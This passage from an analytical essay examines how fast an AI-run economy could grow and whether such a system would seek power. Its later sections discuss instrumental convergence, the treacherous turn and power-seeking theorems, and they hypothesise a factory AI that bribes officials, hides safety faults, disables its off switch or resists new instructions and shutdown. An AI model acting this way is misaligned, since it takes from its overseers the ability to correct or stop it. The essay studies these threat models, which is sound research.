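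In the second stage, robots build more robots and the factories to make them. One of the two estimates for this stage compares what American manufacturing produces in a year with the value of its equipment and buildings. The page gives these as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion for 2022, but the units must be trillions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) series puts manufacturing's value added in 2022 at $2.67 trillion, and its *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts the business assets of all private industries at $33.7 trillion, of which $5.4 trillion is a plausible share for manufacturing. The error doesn't affect the estimate, which depends only on the ratio of the two figures. At that ratio, manufacturers would take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth.

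The ratio doesn't account for compounding, which would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 years. It also leaves out wear, as well as the mines and power stations that manufacturers depend on, which need more capital per dollar of output. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to speed up growth by a factor of two to four, and they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

Their other estimate starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one to two years because building new factories quickly is expensive, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers. The main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". Binder's figures are better evidence because they cover the whole supply chain.

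The third stage relies on very small machines, whose numbers might double in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They also extrapolate from experience curves, which show how costs fall as an industry makes more of something. Depending on the curve, the doubling time would be a few days, a few hours or less than a second by the time robots used 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth. The last figure is absurd, which suggests that these curves are unreliable over a billionfold increase in production.

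Energy is another obstacle to such speeds. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy that went into building it. Industry that runs on solar panels with a payback time of a year can't double every week. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader replies that this limits today's solar panels and not solar power in general, since duckweed also lives on sunlight and doubles very quickly. Duckweed shows that such fast doubling is physically possible, but nobody has a design for a machine that can double that quickly and also make steel.

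### How many robots do factories make now?

The world's factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026). They also made about 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robot arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners.

Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of robot arms, which do useful work in factories, takes about eight years to double. Denain and Rivière also looked at sudden jumps in demand. American fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with huge government funding.

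The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

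This limit is unlikely to last, because makers of reducers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and need no clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already expanding. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which demand surges at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

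Binder's economy has 20 million robots in about its fourth year, which is within the plausible range but not the safer one. However, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building other robots, so their figures suggest a slower start than Binder's. We can infer little from those figures about later growth, when robots would be making the reducers.

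### Could chips keep up?

Chip supply is harder to expand than gearbox supply, because new chip plants take years to build and need ASML's machines. Even so, *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that America's raw computing capacity for AI more than tripled each year in 2024 and 2025. Part of that growth came from more efficient chips, and chipmakers can also switch existing plants from other products to AI chips. The growth therefore does not show that the number of chip plants could double every year.

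In Binder's equation, a long delay has the same effect as a higher price. Suppose a chip plant takes four years to build and the average dollar spent on it waits two years before earning anything. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year, chip plants would require e^(1.2), or 3.3, times as much capital as they would without the delay. The economy could afford this because data centres account for only about 0.5 per cent of its output.

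But this reasoning applies only once growth is steady. In the first few years, however much money was available, all the chips would have to come from plants already built or under construction. A table that groups lithography machines with other chipmaking equipment can also hide a shortage of them. Chips therefore seem more likely to delay the start by several years than to slow the growth that follows.

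That changes if AI workers need much more computing than Binder assumes. Carlsmith's plausible range for the human brain's computing power spans a factor of 10,000. If the true figure were a hundred times the central one, each $425,000 server would replace little more than one worker, and chips would be a very large expense. Binder tests only a tenfold increase. The price of computing keeps falling, so this expense may not last either, but the computing needed per worker is probably the least certain number in his calculation.

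### Ore and oil

Faster growth means mining poorer ore. Copper matters most among the bulk metals. Mined ore averaged about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5 per cent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so Binder reckons that doubling the economy's capital means mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. He estimates that miners would then be working ore with 0.37 per cent copper and would need 1.4 times as much equipment per ton of metal as today. In an economy ten times today's size, the ore would be 0.15 per cent copper and they would need 3.3 times as much.

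Even so, metal mining is such a small part of industry that realistic increases in its costs lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Iron, the metal a growing economy needs most, is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses if the parts are somewhat larger.

At concentrations below about 0.1 per cent, copper no longer forms separate grains of ore, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy growing at 0.59 a year would be ten times as large after four years and more than 300 times as large after ten. Binder's ore figures therefore support a few doublings, but extending them over decades would require assuming new technology.

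Oil would run short sooner. People have burned about half of the recoverable supply, leaving about 1,500 billion barrels. Binder estimates that doubling the economy's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels and that a fivefold increase would take at least 2,500 billion. Gas and coal would last much longer, but burning them on this scale would be disastrous for the climate.

The alternative is to electrify almost everything, which takes more capital. With plants running day and night, and before any delays, Binder's growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is too high, because four hours of storage isn't enough for a winter night. His main estimate of 0.70 only doubles the capital costs of mining and fuel, so that is also too high for an economy that has given up fossil fuels. In his August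 article, Binder puts the doubling time for such an economy closer to two years than to one.

### Construction time

The main estimate assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders use materials gradually, so an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but Denain and Rivière find that comparable projects outside China typically take two years or more. If the delays were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, Binder's growth rate before mining costs would be 0.46, and doubling would take a year and a half.

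Delays matter more when everything else is fast. If capital produces a times its own value every year, and each new machine takes τ years to come into use, the growth rate satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With a half-year delay, raising *a* from 1 to 2 increases growth only from 0.70 to 1.13. Further improvements in production methods therefore add less and less to growth unless construction also speeds up, and an economy that doubled in weeks would have to build its factories in weeks.

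Factory construction in the United States expanded quickly when money became available, but manufacturing output has so far grown much more slowly. Spending on factory construction rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, then fell to $219 billion in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026) data. Manufacturing's value added rose by only 20 per cent from 2021 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

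### Who would buy it all?

Binder argues that demand could support rapid growth, even though an economy that doubles every year seems to need customers who want twice as much every year. He says that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He also expects companies and countries to reinvest much of what they make to keep up with their rivals. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

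This doesn't fully answer the objection. Companies build factories when they expect to sell the products at a profit, and people who have lost their wages to robots may not be able to buy much. Commercial growth could therefore slow long before it reached any physical limit. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

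Premise 1 depends on whether such fast growth is possible. An army that wants drones doesn't need to find customers for them, and neither does an AI that wants more machines for its own purposes. Weak demand is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will soon double every year, but it gives much less protection against someone who wants to use what the factories make rather than sell it.

### Why do economists expect so much less?

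Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu put its contribution to American GDP at about 1 per cent over ten years. Binder objects that this estimate essentially holds AI's abilities at their 2023 level.

The economists Jones and Tonetti offer a better reason for caution, which they call weak links. When production needs many different tasks, improving the machines that do some of them helps little if people must still do the rest. They calculate that American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with their existing machines improving at the actual rate.

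This is strong evidence that partly automated industry would grow slowly, and a reason to expect a large change if the last weak links disappeared. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research, whereas automating research alone might not. The low and high forecasts are therefore mostly about different situations, and the main disagreement is over how soon, if ever, machines could do every necessary task.

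Binder thinks growth would slow little if a few tasks couldn't be automated. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of labour. At his main estimate, that would take three to five years. But this works only if the freed workers can do the remaining job where it needs doing. If that job is maintaining lithography machines and only a few thousand people know how, growth would stall much earlier.

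## Could greater intelligence get round slow experiments and scarce materials?

Binder's main growth estimate assumes that factories keep the production methods of 2017. A superintelligence might find far better ones, and the most alarming forecasts depend on its doing so. The dispute is over how much more a far more intelligent factory system could build in a year than another with the same ore and machines. If the difference is small, an AI's physical power could grow no faster than its industry, but if it is large, an AI could become dangerous while it still owned very little.

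### Thought, experiment and throughput

Whether greater intelligence would help depends on what limits the task. Mathematical proofs and most software are limited only by thought, because a computer can check the result without anyone building anything. AI has advanced furthest on this kind of work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

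Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so this result is strong evidence of what better thinking can do. But a proof needs no new facts about the world, because it follows from axioms mathematicians already have. Nobody can work out that way how long a new alloy will last in a hot, salty pump.

Materials science and medicine depend on experiments for that reason. Engineers can speed up the alloy test by using more heat or heavier loads, but then they have to assume that the metal would fail the same way in normal use, and only a slower test can confirm that.

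Other tasks are limited by throughput, meaning that people know what to do but materials take time to move or change. A container ship takes weeks to cross an ocean, and builders usually judge the strength of concrete after 28 days. Greater intelligence rarely speeds up such a process, but it can often help find a substitute. For example, steam curing gives concrete a useful strength in about a day, and a bolted steel frame doesn't need to cure.

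The invention of artificial fertiliser involved all three limits and two scarce materials. Around 1900 farmers relied on nitrate from Chile, which chemists feared would run out. Fritz Haber used thermodynamics to work out the conditions in which nitrogen from the air would combine with hydrogen, and he had a working apparatus in 1909. One of his best catalysts was osmium, which is among the rarest metals. Alwin Mittasch's team at the chemical company BASF ran thousands of experiments to find a good catalyst made mostly of iron. BASF then had to build a high-pressure plant, which opened in 1913. Greater intelligence can get round a scarce material if a substitute exists, but somebody still has to find the substitute and build the plant.

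### How many rounds of testing?

A simple formula shows what intelligence could save. Suppose that developing an alloy takes n rounds, each with t weeks of thinking and e weeks of making and testing samples. The total time is

T = n(t + e)

Developing the alloy takes 80 weeks if it needs ten rounds, each with two weeks of thinking and six weeks of testing. A system that thought instantly but guessed no better would still need 60 weeks. If it also guessed well enough to need only three rounds, it would finish in 18 weeks. It would always need at least six weeks, the length of one round of testing, unless it skipped testing altogether.

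Good guesses therefore matter much more than fast thinking, and most of the dispute about superintelligence is about n. More laboratories can also reduce n by testing many samples at once, and automation can reduce e because robots can work through the night. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes an early example, NVIDIA's ENPIRE software, which lets robots repeatedly try something, measure the result and try again on their own. But both approaches require more machines, and the disputed claim is about what thinking can do without them.

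### Routes that nobody can foresee

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares run a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people can predict that a superintelligence would win a conflict without being able to predict how. Similarly, a novice playing a top chess program can be certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst surprises in areas that people understand poorly.

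Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay on AI risk, discusses a similar example. Someone in the tenth century who tried to list every way to cool a room would not have thought of air conditioning. The essay replies that we now roughly know the laws of physics, so there are probably no large undiscovered regularities that an AI could exploit in unexpected ways.

That reply is too confident, because known laws can still have consequences that nobody has worked out. Physicists had known the laws of quantum mechanics for about sixty years when, in 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that lost all electrical resistance at a much higher temperature than most theorists expected. But they found it by making ceramics and cooling them, so the example also supports the view that discovery needs experiments.

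Chemistry shows why deduction is so hard. The cost of an exact quantum calculation grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so for all but very small systems chemists use approximations. The speed of a reaction is roughly proportional to

e^(−E/RT)

where E is the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross and RT, which measures the available heat energy, is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole at room temperature. An approximation that gets E wrong by 10 kilojoules per mole, which is a common error, gets the speed wrong by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A chemist who relied on it could easily choose the wrong reaction. Better algorithms would shrink these errors, and finding algorithms is exactly what AI is good at. This is probably the most important way in which thinking could replace experiments.

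Nielsen offers some historical support for the strong view. He argues that deep understanding generally makes the physical world more malleable, for good and ill, and points out that relativity and quantum mechanics helped produce both modern medicine and nuclear weapons. But even brilliant physicists needed enormous plants to produce the bomb material, and most of the Manhattan Project's money went on those plants.

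### "Normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known opponents of the strong view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which both took decades to change the world because people and organisations had to learn to use them. The title of Narayanan's 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, fairly summarises their position.

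One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They say that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects superintelligence soon, disputes both the slow spread and the idea of strict speed limits.

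Later statements of this position are more explicit about how far AI might go. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit society's transformation more than the speed of AI progress does. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

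Much of this evidence is about institutions, so it is less relevant to a factory without people. A hospital has to retrain its doctors and satisfy its regulators before it can rely on a new tool. The factory has no staff to retrain, although it would still depend on slow human organisations as long as it needed parts or permits from them. The sepsis tool is better evidence about experiments, because its faults appeared only in real use. A cleverer designer might have foreseen some of them but probably could not have been sure of finding them all.

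### Wrong parts and slow boats

The engineer George Hotz makes a more physical objection in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. "You cannot take over the world with tokens", he writes, meaning the units of text that AI models produce. His company, comma, sells a device about as complicated as a mobile phone, and he lists what goes wrong. Suppliers send the wrong part, a component misses its specification, something fails at random after twenty minutes, or a chip warps in the soldering oven. A ship from China takes three weeks and a chip takes three months to make, and he says human speed generally isn't what limits either.

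He is right that thinking faster won't speed up the ship. But several of his other examples are problems caused partly by poor thinking. A better engineer writes clearer specifications, checks parts sooner and designs a board that tolerates some warping. Even the ship can be avoided by paying for air freight, as he mentions himself.

The three months each wafer takes also don't limit a chip plant's monthly output. A plant that starts 100,000 wafers a month has about 300,000 in progress at any time and still finishes 100,000 a month. The wait delays the first batch and every redesign. If a chip needs five attempts, the waiting adds up to 15 months, and a designer who gets it right on the second attempt saves nine months.

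Wafers also spend some of the three months queuing between machines. In a simple model, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time that a machine is busy. Reducing u from 95 to 85 per cent cuts the wait by about 70 per cent, but the plant then needs more machines for the same output. Better scheduling can shorten queues without new machines, but it can't make a layer of metal form faster.

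Hotz's objection is strongest against the idea that a superintelligence could quickly do anything it wanted. It barely weakens the slower forecasts of industrial growth, which already include delays for construction and delivery. A system that made ordinary industry double every year or two would still have a lot of power after ten years, even if it often received the wrong parts.

### How hard is each technology?

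In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Denain and Ho (2026) criticise both sides for tending to argue about intelligence in general. They say people have studied how good AI might become, but hardly anyone has studied how hard particular technologies are to develop. They quote Cotra's expectation that an AI civilisation would develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light within a year or two, and question whether a shortage of very good workers is what holds such technologies back.

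One proposed method has three steps. A researcher would define one technology precisely, state what the AI can do, how many copies exist and what machines they control, and then estimate how long development would take. Such studies wouldn't have to predict a superintelligence's ideas. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs could not, the two sides of the debate would at least know which further abilities they disagreed about.

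Their favourite precedent is the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space. His equation can be written as

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(v/u)

where v is the speed the rocket needs and u is the speed of its exhaust. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5, so the rocket must start with about 12 times its final mass, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. Gunpowder, at about 1 kilometre per second, would require a ratio of more than 70,000. Thought alone was enough to reject gunpowder and choose liquid fuel. But the first rocket did not reach space until 41 years later, after engineers had built and blown up a great many engines.

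Denain and Ho admit that they chose successful examples and that failed forecasts might look much worse. They know of only one public study that combines this kind of engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. That study, by Binder, includes a minimal solar power system that robots could double in weeks, which is less time than any ordinary solar panel would need to generate the energy used to make it. This shows what a careful redesign might gain in theory.

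### Protein design as a test

Protein design provides evidence on how far reasoning can replace trial and error. Chemists know the underlying physics but can't calculate everything from it, and a laboratory can test a design fairly quickly. A common task is to design a small protein that binds to a chosen target, as an antibody does.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described proteins that general-purpose models had designed using reasoning and code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, or 10.9 per cent, bound to their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets. At that rate, if the results were independent, a laboratory would need to test only 26 designs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. In 2022, David Baker's group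 at the University of Washington was screening tens of thousands of candidates per target.

GPT-6.2 did only part of this by reasoning. It designed the three-dimensional shapes, but specialised biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. One such model, RFdiffusion, had a success rate of 19 per cent when it came out in 2023. OpenAI points out that these rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen the candidates and on what they count as binding. The success rate was also much higher when the task was closer to something known. When GPT-6 redesigned the binding loops of six existing nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 of 182 versions worked.

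Anthropic's Claude did better by relying more openly on specialised tools. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, reports that Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with success rates of roughly 22 to 35 per cent. The project used 12,500 hours on advanced AI chips and probably more than $100,000 of laboratory testing. Claude also had about 30,000 tokens of instructions on how to run such a project. Horsman concludes that the real innovation was a general model that could coordinate the specialist ones. Coordination is also the skill that a factory system would need most.

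The specialised models are improving too. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announces a model with success rates on computer benchmarks five to ten times higher than its predecessors'. A doctoral student used it to design a pesticide-degrading enzyme in a few days, and says the enzyme works many times better than an earlier one that took months.

For this task, AI has sharply reduced t and n in the formula, while e has changed much less. A single round of testing can now be enough to find a binder. But the specialised models were trained on protein structures that biologists had spent half a century measuring, so part of what looks like reasoning is the reuse of old experimental results. No comparable archive exists for a new furnace lining or a new kind of bearing. Binding is also only the first requirement for a useful protein. A medicine must be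 safe in people and an industrial enzyme must survive for months in a tank, and testing for either takes time.

### Could an AI build molecular factories?

Yudkowsky has long used a much harder example, advanced nanotechnology. In a 2022 passage that Nintil quotes, his simplest account of how a superintelligence might kill everyone relies on the AI developing this technology from biological molecules.

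The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler's machines would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points to build solid objects with nearly every atom in its planned place. A single machine would be too slow to be useful. Placing one atom a second, it would need more than a million billion years to assemble a gram of carbon, which contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. The machines would therefore have to build more machines. Drexler calculated that a mature system weighing one kilogram could make a kilogram of products in about an hour.

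Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He said their "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so too few would fit around a reaction to control it, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler answered in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003 that his design had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery, work without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, so they could not make many useful materials. Drexler said his machines would position molecules mechanically instead of using enzymes. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together would not reliably produce the desired reaction, because many neighbouring atoms also have to move in the right way.

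Experiments have weakened Smalley's case without proving Drexler's. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho used the tip of a microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a chosen iron atom. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used mechanical force to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester reported a molecular machine that moves along a track and joins amino acids in order. It takes hours to form each bond, whereas a ribosome forms several every second. Researchers can therefore make chosen reactions happen at chosen places, at least with a few materials under carefully controlled conditions. The U.S. National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the speed or error rate of a full manufacturing system, and recommended experiments.

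Bacteria are the best evidence that fast molecular replicators are physically possible, since some copy themselves in about twenty minutes. But evolution took billions of years of trial and error to produce them, and they make more bacteria rather than products such as motors. Their existence doesn't show that anyone could design a different replicator to a given specification.

An attempt to simplify a bacterium suggests how difficult it would be to get round slow experiments. Clyde Hutchison and colleagues (2016) wanted a cell with as few genes as possible. Their first design relied mainly on what biologists already knew and didn't produce a living cell. They succeeded after three cycles of designing, building and testing, and even then they did not know what 149 of the cell's 473 genes did. A superintelligence would probably need fewer cycles, but it would start with the same gaps in the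 data and would be designing something much less like any existing organism.

Molecular factories therefore seem possible in principle, but they would probably take years of laboratory work, even for a very intelligent designer. That would give people time to notice, unless the work were hidden inside an industry the AI already controlled. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that some shorter route exists, but it is hard to assign a probability to a route that nobody can describe.

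An AI could be dangerous without any such discovery. Nintil's essay assumes that nanotechnology beyond ordinary biology is impossible and that no new science would make an AI much more powerful. It still concludes that a hostile system with fast reactions, perfect memory and better plans than any human could do great harm, probably beginning by hacking, bribing and impersonating people.

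## Would such a system seek power for its own goals?

According to the oldest argument, an AI would seek power if it had a goal that extends into the future and enough intelligence to see what would help achieve it. It wouldn't need hatred, ambition or any other human emotion. The argument is sound for a system that cares about nothing but its goal. It is harder to tell whether training produces such systems, and the best evidence so far comes from an incident in July 2026.

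### Why a factory system would want land, power and no interruptions

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even an AI with a harmless goal will behave harmfully unless people design it carefully, because it will tend to protect itself and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to file tax returns, but most people file them because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is about goals like this, which are worth pursuing because they help with nearly any other goal. Besides survival and resources, he lists greater intelligence, better technology and keeping one's present goals.

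Suppose the owners of the factory system tell it to maximize its yearly output ten years from now. It needs electricity for every furnace and robot, and a grid operator can cut off customers during a shortage, so it has a reason to own power stations. It also needs land for mines and plants, and has a reason to buy it before rivals do.

An interruption reduces later output more when a system grows quickly. At Binder's main growth rate of 0.59 a year, stopping for one year would reduce output at the end of the decade by about 45 per cent. A firm growing at 3 per cent a year would lose only about 3 per cent. New instructions could reduce output just as much. If the owners decided in the third year to halve production and clean up the river, the system would predict lower output, which is worse by its present standard, so it would have a reason to prevent the change.

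A good manager would do most of this anyway, and the owners might be delighted. The system becomes dangerous when the easiest way to secure electricity or land is to bribe an official, hide a safety fault or disable the off switch.

Whether defiance is worthwhile depends on the alternative. Suppose that obeying gives the system a share c of the output it could reach if nobody interfered. Defying its owners gives it all of that output with probability p, and nothing if it fails. If it cares only about expected output, it defies them when

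p > c

A system that gets 80 per cent of what it wants by cooperating needs a better than 80 per cent chance of winning before seizing power is the better choice. Bostrom similarly notes that extra resources may not be worth the effort to an agent that lacks the technology to acquire them easily or has rivals of similar strength. This comparison also explains Bostrom's treacherous turn, because the same system could cooperate while its chance of winning was low and stop when that chance rose, without any change in its goals.

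### Does intelligence bring better goals?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A system clever enough to run the world's mines would presumably understand that making machines endlessly is a foolish goal, but the thesis implies that this understanding need not change its goal. The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough desire could outweigh whatever motivation moral beliefs supply. As a modest example from ordinary software, improving a route planner makes it better at finding the fastest road both to a hospital and to a bank that its user plans to rob.

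In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist, and not only as impractical mathematical ideals. He is probably right, but this leaves open which goals developers are likely to produce. Bostrom thought in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. This looks less convincing now that the leading systems learn from vast amounts of human writing. They can discuss complicated human values in detail, though that doesn't show they act on those values.

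### One outcome against three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned a version of instrumental convergence into a theorem.

In a small example, the factory system can either let its owners shut it down or stay on and choose to make robots, ships or solar panels. If each of these four outcomes has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is therefore best in three cases out of four. If staying on led to a choice of 99 outcomes, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

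The theorem doesn't require random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and only six of those put the 4 on shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general version, subject to some conditions on how the environment branches. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other.

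They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's current position.
- R(s) is the reward for being there, which they subtract because the agent can no longer change it.
- V(s) is the largest total reward that the agent could collect from there onwards.
- γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards. The fraction containing it keeps the result finite for very patient agents.

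The average is over the possible reward functions. If the rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each outcome is permanent once chosen, the system's power is 0.5 if it is shut down and 0.75 if it stays on.

Turner and colleagues also apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but ignoring its usual score. For most possible rewards, an agent that maximises its average reward does better by not letting a ghost catch it immediately, because survival can lead to thousands of outcomes and "game over" is only one.

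The theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best policy in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. Real systems don't exactly meet any of these conditions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that are far from optimal, including some that learn from experience, so this limitation probably doesn't defeat the argument.

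A more serious problem is that the theorem weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally, while developers choose rewards on purpose. If the owners run thousands of shutdown drills and reward the system for stopping, stopping may well have the highest reward, however many alternatives there are. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that this may be hard.

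Rewards can also be closely related. If the factory system values robots, ships and solar panels equally, and only as "output", it is comparing just two rewards, one for output and one for being shut off. Staying on is then best in one case out of two instead of three out of four.

The theorem is therefore a reason for developers not to expect a safe attitude to shutdown to arise by accident. It doesn't show how hard it would be to train one, or prove that an agent would take power from anyone else. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that it would, and say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense means disempowering others.

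### When power is easy to compare

The philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a more general result in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He considers agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value by their own standards. He assumes almost nothing about those standards, except that the agents aren't indifferent between all outcomes. He defines an agent as having more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for what happens.

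He proves that an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers every option of the second and more. If the first improves on the second in every direction, as extra money or electricity roughly would, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get there.

But most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney also proves that no ranking by power can predict all of them. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two, and an example with four illustrates it. Suppose an agent can have either a veto or a push. The veto rules out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The push raises the chance of one outcome to one half and leaves each of the others at one in six.

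| What the agent wants | Chance of success with the veto | Chance of success with the push |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 83% |
| To get one good outcome | 33% | 50% |

Nobody can say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, the factory system might have to choose between owning a copper mine and having influence over a minister.

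The problem largely disappears for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every goal is easier to achieve with such power, so an agent with a good chance of gaining it would be tempted to try unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would require great sacrifices. Tarsney thinks his result predicts much less about agents whose powerful rivals put near-absolute power out of reach. Premise 2 of the argument for danger therefore depends partly on premise 1, because an AI would have more reason to seek overwhelming power if it could easily turn its intelligence into such power.

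The best reply is that Tarsney assumes we know nothing about an agent's goals, but developers know something about them. He considers an AI that is averse to seeking power, and answers that without knowing its preferences, we should think aversion as likely as attraction. Safety training is meant to make aversion much more likely. Tarsney concedes that real systems may have values that make them uninterested in power, and he isn't sure how hard it will be to align them. His result assumes that training doesn't affect an AI's attitude to power, so the remaining dispute is about how reliable training is.

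### Useful, tempting and catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of instrumental convergence have proved much less than they need. Showing that power would help an agent achieve its goals doesn't show that the agent would pursue power, let alone enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI could have several goals too.

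He makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. One is that it is mainly about avoiding shutdown, which matters if people are trying to stop a hostile AI but gives no reason to expect hostility.

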